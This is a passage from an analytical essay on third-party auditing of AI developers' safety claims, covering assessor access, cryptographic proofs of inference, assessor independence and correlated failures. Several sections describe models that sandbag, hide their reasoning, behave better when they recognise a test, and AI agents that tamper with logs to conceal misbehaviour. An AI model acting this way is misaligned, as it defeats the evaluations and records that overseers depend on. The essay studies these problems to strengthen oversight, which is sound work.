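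METR could find the miscounted answer and the crude scale only because Anthropic had shared unpublished material. Anthropic may have been right about what the fifth respondent meant, since its staff could ask. But METR needed little inside access for the evidence that finally persuaded it. That is reassuring only for models on public sale, because an internal model has no public record. METR's review explicitly didn't cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were already using when the review began.

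METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement that let Anthropic redact sensitive information from the review, and because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic also had a general right to veto publication. It made no redactions and didn't use the veto. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if it was never published. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions.

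### What each kind of access can rule out

The kind of access an assessor needs depends on how a claim could be false. The miscounted survey response was discovered through correspondence, but a hidden ability might show up only if someone retrained the model.

| Access | What the assessor can make unlikely | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The product fails easily in the ways tested | The company uses a stronger model internally, or the model behaves better when tested |
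| Raw reasoning | The model openly plans to cheat, deceive or underperform | It does so without writing it down |
| Weights or fine-tuning | Refusals or deliberate underperformance hide an ability that modest retraining would bring out | The model has a trigger that nobody thought to look for |
| Training records | The company rewarded the behaviour in question, or trained the model on the test | Records are missing, altered or too numerous to read |
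| Staff | People know of a problem that the documents leave out | Nobody noticed it, or those who did won't talk |

An assessor with access only to the public product can test the claim that a model can't automate AI research by giving it research tasks and seeing whether it fails. If it does, an assessor who can also read the model's raw reasoning may see why. The model may have misunderstood the task, or it may have written that it would be better not to do too well.

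Fine-tuning can help show whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it. A model that declines a task or deliberately does it badly may do it well after a little training on correct answers. If it still fails after a serious attempt to train it, it is more likely to lack the ability. Assessors can often fine-tune a model through a service the developer runs, without having the weights. With the weights, researchers can also study the model's internal activity while it works, as the successful teams did in the planted-goal experiment.

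The training records matter partly because they help the assessor judge how far to trust the raw reasoning. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning looks bad, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks more innocent without changing its behaviour. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic how much training pressure of this kind its models had been under, which METR couldn't have learned from the reasoning alone.

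The 2025 review is also the best public example of what an assessor can learn from staff and internal documents. METR reviewed the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. It received the unredacted report, a critical review by another team at Anthropic, and sample data from earlier tests. METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR expected its conclusion to depend on, then followed up on some answers in writing and in calls. For example, it asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, and asked about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model and what the company had done about it. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it.

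This correspondence improved the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, while the final review listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was low. It could also compare the redacted and unredacted versions and tell readers that the cuts were small, that Anthropic had marked them all, and that on balance they were justified.

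An assessor who relies on records and interviews still depends on the company to have kept the records and on employees to know what happened. AI agents could also tamper with those records. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were beginning to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and recommended protecting the tools that record what agents do as carefully as other critical security systems. If an agent could have edited the logs, reading them may make an assessor more confident without justifying the added confidence.

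### When a model recognises the test

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, which would make the measured rate of bad behaviour too low. Test questions often look artificial, with a tidy scenario and an obvious temptation, and well-known tests may appear in the model's training data.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of ordinary cases but never when it recognises a test. An assessor gives it 1,000 test scenarios and it recognises 800 of them. It misbehaves in 10 per cent of the remaining 200, or 20 scenarios, so the assessor reports a rate of 2 per cent, a fifth of the true figure.

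Access to the raw reasoning helps if the model writes down that it suspects a test, because the assessor can set those cases aside. But if it writes this down in only half of the 800 cases, the assessor discards 400 scenarios and finds 20 failures in the other 600. The measured failure rate rises to 3.3 per cent, which is still much too low.

It is difficult to measure how often models recognise a test without writing it down. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR mostly agreed, but thought the argument didn't apply to simple reasoning, such as noticing that a situation is a test. In theory, METR thought, the model could have done a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would have missed. METR considered this unlikely for Opus 4, partly because the model was too limited to do much harm,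 and lowered its confidence only slightly. Limited ability is less reassuring now because newer models are far more capable.

If a model can recognise tests, assessors should preferably use scenarios taken from real work, or examine the work itself. A model helping an engineer repair a company's code has no test to recognise. Adding more test scenarios doesn't solve the problem, since a model that recognises 80 per cent of 1,000 scenarios as tests will probably recognise 80 per cent of 10,000. Assessors can also compare the model's behaviour on public tests with its behaviour on private scenarios that closely resemble ordinary use. A large gap would suggest that the public results are misleading, although it could also arise because one set is harder than the other.

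### What more access costs in security

Attackers also target assessors. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. In the second, attackers systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident. The stolen key mattered little because anyone could already use those models, but a key to an unreleased model without safeguards would have been far more valuable.

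Testing the public product adds almost no risk. Raw reasoning is more sensitive, because a rival could use a large collection of it to train its own model to reason similarly. Weights are the most dangerous thing to lose, because the developer can't recall a stolen copy. Training records are less directly useful to a criminal but may be worth more to a competitor. When Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence in November, it told METR it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

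Interviews with staff are less of a burden on a company than their position at the bottom of the table might suggest. An engineer can explain why a survey response didn't count without revealing how to build the model. An interview can also replace a request for thousands of documents if the engineer can identify the few that matter. People may say more than they intended, and a company can't take back what an assessor has heard. Even so, companies worried about theft should be more willing to offer interviews than weights.

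The risk of a leak also depends heavily on where assessors work. Suppose 600 employees can already read a company's training records. Giving six assessors access to the same system raises the risk by about 1 per cent if each person is equally likely to leak the records. If the company instead sends a copy to the assessors' office, thieves have a second network to attack, which may be much less secure. Assessors should therefore examine evidence on the company's own systems where possible.

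### Proof without disclosure

The simplest way to do this is to use a secure room, where assessors read documents or run tests on the company's premises and leave without copies. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material to only part of an auditing team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse information too sensitive for the assessors to see directly. This would save time and protect secrets, but the assessors would have to trust the AI system, which is harder to justify if it is the developer's own model and the documents concern that model's misconduct.

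A secure room gives outsiders no proof, so they must believe the assessors' account. Its advantage is flexibility, since an assessor reading an incident log can ask about an odd entry that no one had thought to cover in the agreed questions.

Confidential computing removes some of the need for trust. Certain chips can run a program in a sealed area of memory that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to read. The chip also signs a statement identifying the program and data it loaded. A developer could put its weights into the sealed area and an assessor could put in a secret set of questions. Only the results would come out, so the assessor couldn't steal the model and the developer couldn't train it on the questions. Both sides would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope that nobody had found a way into the sealed memory, as researchers have with earlier chips.

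Cryptographic proofs rely on mathematics instead of a sealed chip. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes the problem FlashProve addresses. A customer who sends a question over the internet can't tell which model answered, and an evaluator can't tell whether the model it tested is the one customers get.

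A provider can publish a mathematical fingerprint of a model's weights, then produce a proof for each reply that the model with that fingerprint generated it. Anyone who has the fingerprint, the question and the reply can check the proof without seeing the weights, and the check fails if another model generated the reply. Anthropic tried this on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters. Making the fingerprint took about 39 minutes, and it can be used for roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models process) is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor with 24 threads can check it in 17 seconds.

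These figures are practical for a safety test. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second on one high-end graphics card, so for a test of 10,000 questions of full length:

10,000 × 1,024 tokens ÷ 110 tokens per second ≈ 93,000 seconds, or 26 hours

10,000 × 17 seconds to check each proof = 170,000 seconds, or 47 hours

An evaluator could shorten both steps by using more machines. Proving every reply to every customer would take far more computing. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), proving takes 70 to 95 times as much graphics-card time as ordinary software needs to process the same text. A provider could instead prove a random sample, if it couldn't predict which replies the evaluator would pick.

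The prototype's limits matter more than its cost. It can handle only 1,024 tokens (about 750 English words) at a time, so it can't yet cover a research task that lasts for hours. It also works only on a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and no randomness, while commercial services usually calculate with rounded decimals and add some randomness to their replies. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number version's first choice at every word fragment. An honest provider could therefore fail a strict check, and a looser check gives weaker assurance. Anthropic hasn't announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services. Help Net Security notes that the company also won't promise that the research paper, the formally verified protocol and the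 running code all match.

A better version could still be very useful, because it could prove that a named model took a named test and gave certain answers, and that customers later received replies from the same model. Brundage and colleagues want an audit finding to lapse automatically when one of its assumptions stops being true, and a changed fingerprint would be a clear signal that this had happened. But the fingerprint would identify only the model. In the GPT-5.5 case, several safeguards were separate programs around the model, so the developer would also have had to prove that those were running.

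None of these methods can prove that a test measures the danger. With suitable cryptography, Anthropic could have proved that exactly 16 employees took part in its survey, that nobody changed their answers, and that 15 ended up below 50 per cent. This would have exposed the miscount, but METR would still have had to read the question to notice that "below 50 per cent" is a poor measure of a very low risk. A proof also can't reveal a stronger model that the company never fingerprinted, or show whether a model recognised that it was being tested.

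### Comparing teams with different access

METR was able to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version described a substantial speed-up from AI, though of less than a factor of two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. A public reader would have concluded that the speed-up was definitely below two, while METR concluded that it was about two. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that the public report "overall understates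 the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's longer investigation, in which a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on internal data and about fifteen interviews. The team estimated that scores on Anthropic's main index of model ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The unreleased models were important to this result. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise steady progress.

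Wider access seems to have changed the answer, but other factors may have contributed. The same organisation made all these judgements, and its early impressions may have influenced the later ones. Anthropic's models also changed in the meantime, so part of the difference between August and November may be real progress. The August report covered February to July, and two of the unreleased models that METR counted finished training only after that period, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

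The November assessment also gives some support to developers' argument that outsiders need context to interpret data. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the same data. When it included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Employees said in informal polls and interviews that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. Productivity is different from model improvement, but an assessor who had only the employees' figure might have drawn a much more dramatic conclusion.

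A proper experiment would separate access from context. Several teams would judge the same claim on the same date, under four conditions:

| | No briefing from staff | Full briefing from staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Public product only** | Neither access nor context | Context without access |
| **Internal models and records** | Access without context | Both |

Each team would write down its verdict and its confidence before talking to the others. Each group should have several teams so that one unusually good team can't decide the result. Three teams per group would make 12 in total. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the cheapest kind of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, so the 12 teams would cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million.

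For a real claim, such as one about research automation, nobody would know for certain which team was right, so the organisers would also need models with known faults. They could plant a hidden goal in one model, train another to conceal an ability, and leave a third unmodified to see which teams raise a false alarm. The earlier planted-goal experiment similarly tested one kind of fault, but with only one team on the outside.

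Suppose ten of the models have faults. The critics are mostly right if teams with neither access nor context find two of the faults, teams with only a briefing find three, and teams with only records find seven. The developers are right that context matters if teams with only records find three and adding a briefing raises that to eight. That result would support letting assessors talk to more employees rather than keeping them out. Developers would have a good argument for restricting access only if the teams with the public product did about as well as everyone else.

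Researchers could begin without any developer's consent, and without putting any company's secrets at risk, by planting faults in models that anyone can download and briefing the assessors themselves. They would learn less about interviews from such a trial, because a researcher who planted a fault has no product launch to protect when answering an assessor's questions.

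## Whether assessors can stay independent of the companies they assess

An assessor that sees all the evidence can still go easy on a developer if it needs something from that developer. The most familiar tie is money, since a developer that pays for an assessment can hire someone else next time. Access can have the same influence without any payment, because an organisation that exists to study unreleased models has little to study once developers stop supplying them. Staff also move between assessors and developers, so an assessor may be judging former colleagues or a future employer. Shared assumptions about which dangers matter and what counts as good evidence could also make an assessor more lenient.

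Removing one tie between assessors and the companies they assess may leave the others in place. A nonprofit assessor that refuses all payment can still lose its access, and a ban on moving between assessors and companies doesn't stop their staff from thinking alike.

### How pressure weakens a favourable verdict

Suppose developers submit 1,000 models, of which 100 are unsafe. An assessor passes 95 per cent of the safe models and, because its tests are imperfect, 20 per cent of the unsafe ones. Now suppose its ties to the developers lead it to give them the benefit of the doubt, so it passes 60 per cent of the unsafe models.

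| | No pressure | Under pressure | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe models passed, out of 900 | 855 | 855 | 900 |
| Unsafe models passed, out of 100 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Share of all models passed | 87.5% | 91.5% | 100% |
| Chance that a passed model is unsafe | 2.3% | 6.6% | 10% |

The last row is the number of unsafe models passed divided by all the models passed:

20 ÷ (855 + 20) ≈ 2.3 per cent

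60 ÷ (855 + 60) ≈ 6.6 per cent

A pass lowers the estimated chance of danger by more than three-quarters if the assessor is not under pressure, but by only about a third if it is. A pass from an assessor that approves everything does not change the estimate.

The approval rate rises by only four percentage points under pressure, which a customer counting approvals would hardly notice. But re-examining 200 of the approved models would turn up about 13 unsafe ones instead of about five.

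Nobody has to lie for this to happen, because an odd result is easier to dismiss when the client is waiting to launch.

### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to relieve this kind of pressure comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996 the state has required many of its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator.

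Audit teams had to get a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its licence for a false report. But plants could buy a report for $200 to $300, which was less than it cost to collect and analyse the samples, so some auditors presumably never took any.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of these plants at random and changed four things for two years:

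- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, nearly twice what the other plants paid on average.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been close to the repeated ones.

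The remaining plants still chose and paid their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers had the colleges re-check some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. For one air pollutant, suspended particles, the auditors had reported 7 per cent of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

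Across all pollutants, auditors under the old arrangement falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more pollution at the plants that hadn't hired them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

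In the re-checks, about 44 per cent of readings at the ordinary plants were above the limit. If nearly all the auditors' errors favoured the plants, the auditors let through about 65 per cent of violations under the old arrangement and about 14 per cent under the new one. By this rough comparison, the invented assessor's rise from 20 to 60 per cent under pressure is plausible, at least in a badly run market.

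Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors than at the other plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also contributed to the average effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

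Because the four changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. Two results hint that the accuracy payments and the re-checks each had an effect. Reported pollution jumped when the payments began, and auditors whom the colleges had recently re-checked also became more accurate at plants that still paid for their own audits. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. For instance, if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to an auditor even with re-checks.

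### What would carry over to AI

A central fund would be the easiest part to copy. A 0.1 per cent levy on a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would raise $20 million, enough for 20 audits at $1 million each.

Assigning assessors at random would be harder for AI because there are so few of them. Gujarat had 42 audit firms doing much the same job in the first year of the experiment. Andrew Freedman of Fathom estimates that there are a few dozen AI evaluation organisations worldwide, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Many of them specialise, and an organisation that tests for biological risks can't simply take over a study of deception. Only two or three organisations may be able to assess a particular safety claim.

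Re-checks could in one way work better for AI than for pollution. The colleges usually arrived several days after the auditor, by which time a factory's emissions might have changed. A developer can store the exact model that an assessor tested, and a second team can run the same tests on it. But the second team needs the same access, including the same settings and any internal records the first assessor used. The regulator in Gujarat could send a team into a plant unannounced, whereas an American developer can currently refuse a second assessor or take weeks to negotiate a contract with one.

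Paying assessors for accuracy is the hardest part to copy. Repeating a pollution reading is a good way to check it, but a model may still have a dangerous ability that two teams both failed to find. Assessors could instead earn bonuses for finding faults that researchers had planted in test models. That would reward skill and effort, though assessors might become better at finding planted faults than natural ones.

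The factories also had a reason to respond to honest reports, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. No American official has comparable routine powers over AI models. Honest assessments could still help customers choose a model, but without penalties they would put less pressure on developers to fix problems the assessments found.

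### What finance has and hasn't tested

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affects ratings. Griffin and Tang studied an agency where two teams judged the same complex debt products. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the agency's business, and the gap between them predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers had more business at stake.

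These studies compare ratings that already existed, so they are weaker evidence than a randomised experiment, but they suggest that the payer can influence a verdict even when the assessor is a large firm with a reputation to protect. In 2008 the agencies agreed with New York's attorney general to take payment upfront. This makes it harder for a borrower to withhold the fee after an unwelcome rating, but the borrower could still choose another agency for its next bond.

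After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, American lawmakers had a similar chance to change who chooses a company's auditor. Enron's accounts had been misleading, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to decide who may audit public companies and to investigate and fine auditors. The law also restricted the other services auditors may sell to companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock-market regulator, wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't require this, and companies continued to pay their own auditors.

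It is hard to tell how well these reforms worked, because no randomly chosen group of companies stayed under the old rules for comparison. Brundage and colleagues believe that financial auditing had become a rubber stamp before the 2008 crisis, even though the oversight board had existed for several years by then. If they are right, the board and the limits on consulting weren't enough, though audits might have been even worse without them.

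The reforms also cannot show what would happen if companies stopped choosing and paying their auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. Their own experiment in Gujarat also gives reason to doubt that rotating auditors regularly is enough by itself, since the state already limited how long an auditor could stay with a plant and false reports were still common.

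### How independent today's AI assessors are

METR refuses payment for its evaluations, but it still depends on developers for free access to their models. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, it said that free computing and its work with non-public models create an incentive for "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR has nonetheless contradicted Anthropic in public.

Controlling access also gives developers a say over what assessors publish. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. Anthropic held a similar veto over METR's review in the spring but did not use it. METR disclosed both arrangements, so readers can decide how much to discount its findings, but they can't tell whether METR softened its wording before anyone asked it to.

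Transluce has published unusually detailed terms for its six weeks at OpenAI. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs, lend it devices and office space, and approve the staff it sends. Transluce can request more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though Transluce will study at least one. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will get the full findings, and Transluce will publish a list of the access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. Both are useful protections, but the public will still learn least about the internal models, which outsiders can't test themselves.

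Developers' control over access also lets them decide how long assessors have. NPR reported that SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to test GPT-6 Astra before release but received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the shortfall. If it had refused the test, Astra would probably have been released without its findings. Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

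The same weakness affected METR's new work at OpenAI. In October, METR proposed a broad method for assessing whether a developer's models are misaligned. Mother Jones reports that when OpenAI announced its agreement with METR in November, a footnote described the scope as "less expansive" than that proposal.

Commercial assessors have a more ordinary conflict of interest. Anthropic is paying Accenture for an evaluation, and Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to persuade businesses to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. A harsh finding could make those tools harder for Accenture's consultants to sell. After Enron, lawmakers limited the other services that auditors could sell to their audit clients because of similar conflicts. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the conflict. Accenture could put the two teams under separate managers and keep sales staff away from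 the findings, but outsiders would have to trust it to do so.

### Colleagues, friends and effective altruism

Some ties between assessors and developers are personal. METR works in a research centre shared with staff from AI developers. It disclosed that some people who worked on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with developers' staff. It has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

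Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports two further examples. An Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR, and one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation had ended. That would mean he was not on the board while his spouse was investigating the company, but people often discuss a board appointment well before it happens. The couple may have done nothing wrong, but a stricter rule would have spared readers from having to judge whether they had.

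Defenders of these connections argue that the field is small and that people who have built advanced models are good at testing them. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed. A former Anthropic researcher may know which records to ask for. The danger is greatest when an evaluator still hopes to join a developer, because a hostile report could hurt their chances of being hired.

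Critics also object to some assessors' connections with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways to do good and many of whose members worry about catastrophes from AI. Curi writes that some White House officials and AI executives see established safety groups as too close to the leading AI companies. Friendship with a developer's staff would tend to make an assessor too lenient, while a strong prior belief that AI is dangerous might make it too strict.

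Assessors can also be too strict. Suppose a worried assessor passes only 70 per cent of safe models and 10 per cent of unsafe ones. Of the 1,000 hypothetical models, 1.6 per cent of those that passed would be unsafe, compared with 2.3 per cent for the unpressured assessor. But 270 safe models would fail instead of 45. Developers could fairly complain, and customers would lose useful products.

A shared outlook also affects which questions people ask, and may be one reason assessors have paid little attention to harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Weapons, hacking and deception may be more serious, but if developers and assessors formed their views in the same community, neither may be inclined to ask what is missing. Adding people from consumer protection or medicine would help more with this problem than a new payment scheme.

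### When a developer buys the assessor

A developer can also end an assessor's independence by buying the assessor. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the four organisations now working inside OpenAI. An OpenAI executive floated a price of more than $5 billion last summer, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, which relays a report by The Information. Goodfire had been valued at $1.25 billion when it raised money in February. Sam Altman took part in the discussions, but they didn't lead to a deal. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

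Goodfire's decision to stay independent is mildly reassuring, but its reason for doing so also gives it an interest in keeping developers as customers. The possibility of another offer to buy the company could matter more than any fee, since the reported price would equal the fees from 5,000 audits at $1 million each. Goodfire is also studying OpenAI's models after Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, invested $1 million in it in 2025. These interests would be more troubling if Goodfire were auditing OpenAI instead of mainly helping its researchers.

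Meta's investment in Scale AI called into question the independence of an assessor with an official role. Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, had agreed with the American government's AI Safety Institute to develop new ways of testing models. Developers could have Scale test their models and, if they wished, share the results with government institutes in several countries. According to press reports in June 2025, Meta then took a stake of about 49 per cent in Scale, and Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. After that, a rival developer that sent Scale an unreleased model would have been giving it to a company about half owned by Meta. Even if Scale kept rivals' information confidential and scored every model fairly, its favourable assessments of Meta's models would have been less credible.

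OpenAI's reported purchase of Promptfoo, a firm that makes software for testing AI models, is harder to document. TinyFish's *Market Pulse* describes what seems to be the same deal without naming either company. In its account, a major AI provider announced plans to buy an open-source tool that about 130,000 developers had used to stress-test models from every major provider. Because the code is open, users can check whether the new owner has changed it to make its own models look better, and they can keep using an older copy. They would find it harder to notice if the owner neglected tests on which its models do badly.

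In October, OpenAI was also in talks to buy Trail of Bits, a well-known security auditor, according to Protos' *OpenAI eyes security firm purchase amid office bugging scandal*. A developer with serious security problems has good reasons to want security auditors on its staff, and they may make its models safer. But each purchase turns an outside assessor into part of the developer and leaves customers with fewer alternatives. Regulators could require an assessor to disclose purchase talks and stop assessing the possible buyer until some time after the talks end.

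### Which remedies might work

Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way to pay auditors, because there is too little evidence. They list levies, funds run by regulators, and payment by insurers or large customers as options to study. They do recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between auditors and the companies they audit, in either direction, and they would model their proposed overseer of auditors on the American accounting board.

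| Remedy | What it would weaken | What it would leave | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The developer's control of payment | Control of access; shopping for a lenient assessor if the developer still chooses | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package |
| Assigned assessors | The reward for a lenient reputation | Limits on what the developer shows; shared outlook | Worked in Gujarat as part of a package |
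| Cooling-off periods | The hope of a job with the developer | Friendships and shared outlook | Not tested in Gujarat |
| An overseer of assessors | The temptation to do careless or biased work | The overseer's own ties | Mixed, from American accounting |

Pooled fees should be combined with assigned assessors, because a developer that can still choose its assessor can reward leniency with more work, whoever pays. Random assignment would also make assessors less afraid of losing access, because their next job would no longer depend on the last client's goodwill. The law would have to require developers to admit whoever was assigned, since they could otherwise refuse any assessor they disliked.

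Cooling-off periods would take a significant share of staff out of such a small field. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced models. Suppose there are 300, and 30 move to or from a developer each year. If each had to wait a year before doing related work, the field would lose the equivalent of a tenth of its staff. A narrower rule would reduce that loss, for example by letting a former Anthropic employee assess OpenAI immediately but requiring a wait before they assess Anthropic.

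An overseer could catch problems that fixed rules miss, such as an assessor that is always a little too generous to one client. It would have to repeat some of the assessor's work, since the final report would seldom reveal the bias. The overseer would itself need protection from the industry and from politicians, as the White House's treatment of the American testing centre has shown.

A fair trial would compare these arrangements on the same kind of work. Suppose eight developers each make 40 checkable safety claims a year. The organisers send a random half of the 320 claims to assigned assessors paid from a common fund, and developers choose and pay assessors for the rest. Both groups of assessors get the same access. A separate team then repeats 40 assessments from each group without knowing the original verdicts.

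If assessors wrongly approved claims as often as Gujarat's auditors wrongly reported compliance, the team would find about 12 false approvals among the 40 from chosen assessors and two among the 40 from assigned ones. A gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, though less so if claims from the same developer tend to fail together. The team could easily miss a smaller gap. The organisers should also record whether assigned assessors reject more sound claims, because an assessor can avoid false approvals by rejecting almost every claim.

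To study cooling-off periods, researchers could compare the verdicts of evaluators who later joined a client with those of colleagues who stayed, and repeat the tests to establish who was right. To study the effect of an overseer, they could measure whether assessors become more accurate after an inspection. They should also check whether developers fix more faults before release, as the researchers in Gujarat measured the factories' emissions as well as the auditors' honesty.

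## Whether several assessors fail independently

Two assessors with no ties to a developer can still miss the same danger. They may run the same public tests, hire from the same few research groups, or score replies with the same AI model. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault defeats several checks at once. The value of a second assessor depends largely on how often that happens.

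### How much a second assessor adds

Suppose two assessors examine a set of dangerous models, and each misses the danger with probability p. Let X equal 1 if the first assessor misses it and 0 if not, and define Y in the same way for the second. Both miss the danger when X and Y are both 1, so the chance of a double miss is the average value of XY:

P(both miss) = E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The first term is p × p. The covariance equals the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, each of which is √(p(1 − p)). This gives:

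P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If ρ is 0, the assessors' misses are unrelated. If it is 1, they always miss the same dangers. For assessors who each miss 20 per cent:

| Correlation ρ | Calculation | Chance that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 + 0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 | 12% |
| 1 | 0.04 + 0.16 | 20% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second assessor still helps, but the pair misses three times as many dangers as two independent assessors would. When the first assessor misses a danger, the second also misses it 60 per cent of the time. At a correlation of 1, the two always reach the same result, so the customer gains nothing by paying for the second.

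Independence between assessors can matter more than their individual skill. If two assessors each miss 10 per cent of dangers and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 5.5 per cent of dangers. Two independent assessors who each miss 20 per cent would both miss 4 per cent.

Adding a third or a tenth assessor doesn't help with a danger that none of their methods can detect. Suppose 10 per cent of dangers are of this kind, and each assessor independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each one's overall miss rate is still 20 per cent, but for n assessors the chance that all of them miss is:

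0.10 + 0.90 × (1/9)ⁿ

| Number of assessors | With the shared blind spot | If fully independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 4% |
| 3 | 10.1% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 10.0% | 0.00001% |

Only a method that detects some of the dangers in the blind spot can lower the 10 per cent floor.

Extra assessors also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly objects to 5 per cent of safe models and any objection stops a release, five independent assessors will block about 23 per cent of safe models. A high correlation between their errors would help the developer here, because the assessors would object to the same few models.

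### One firm's mistake at four developers

The clearest case in AI involves Irregular, a security firm that tests the hacking abilities of unreleased models for several leading developers. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google got into real organisations' computer systems during Irregular's tests.

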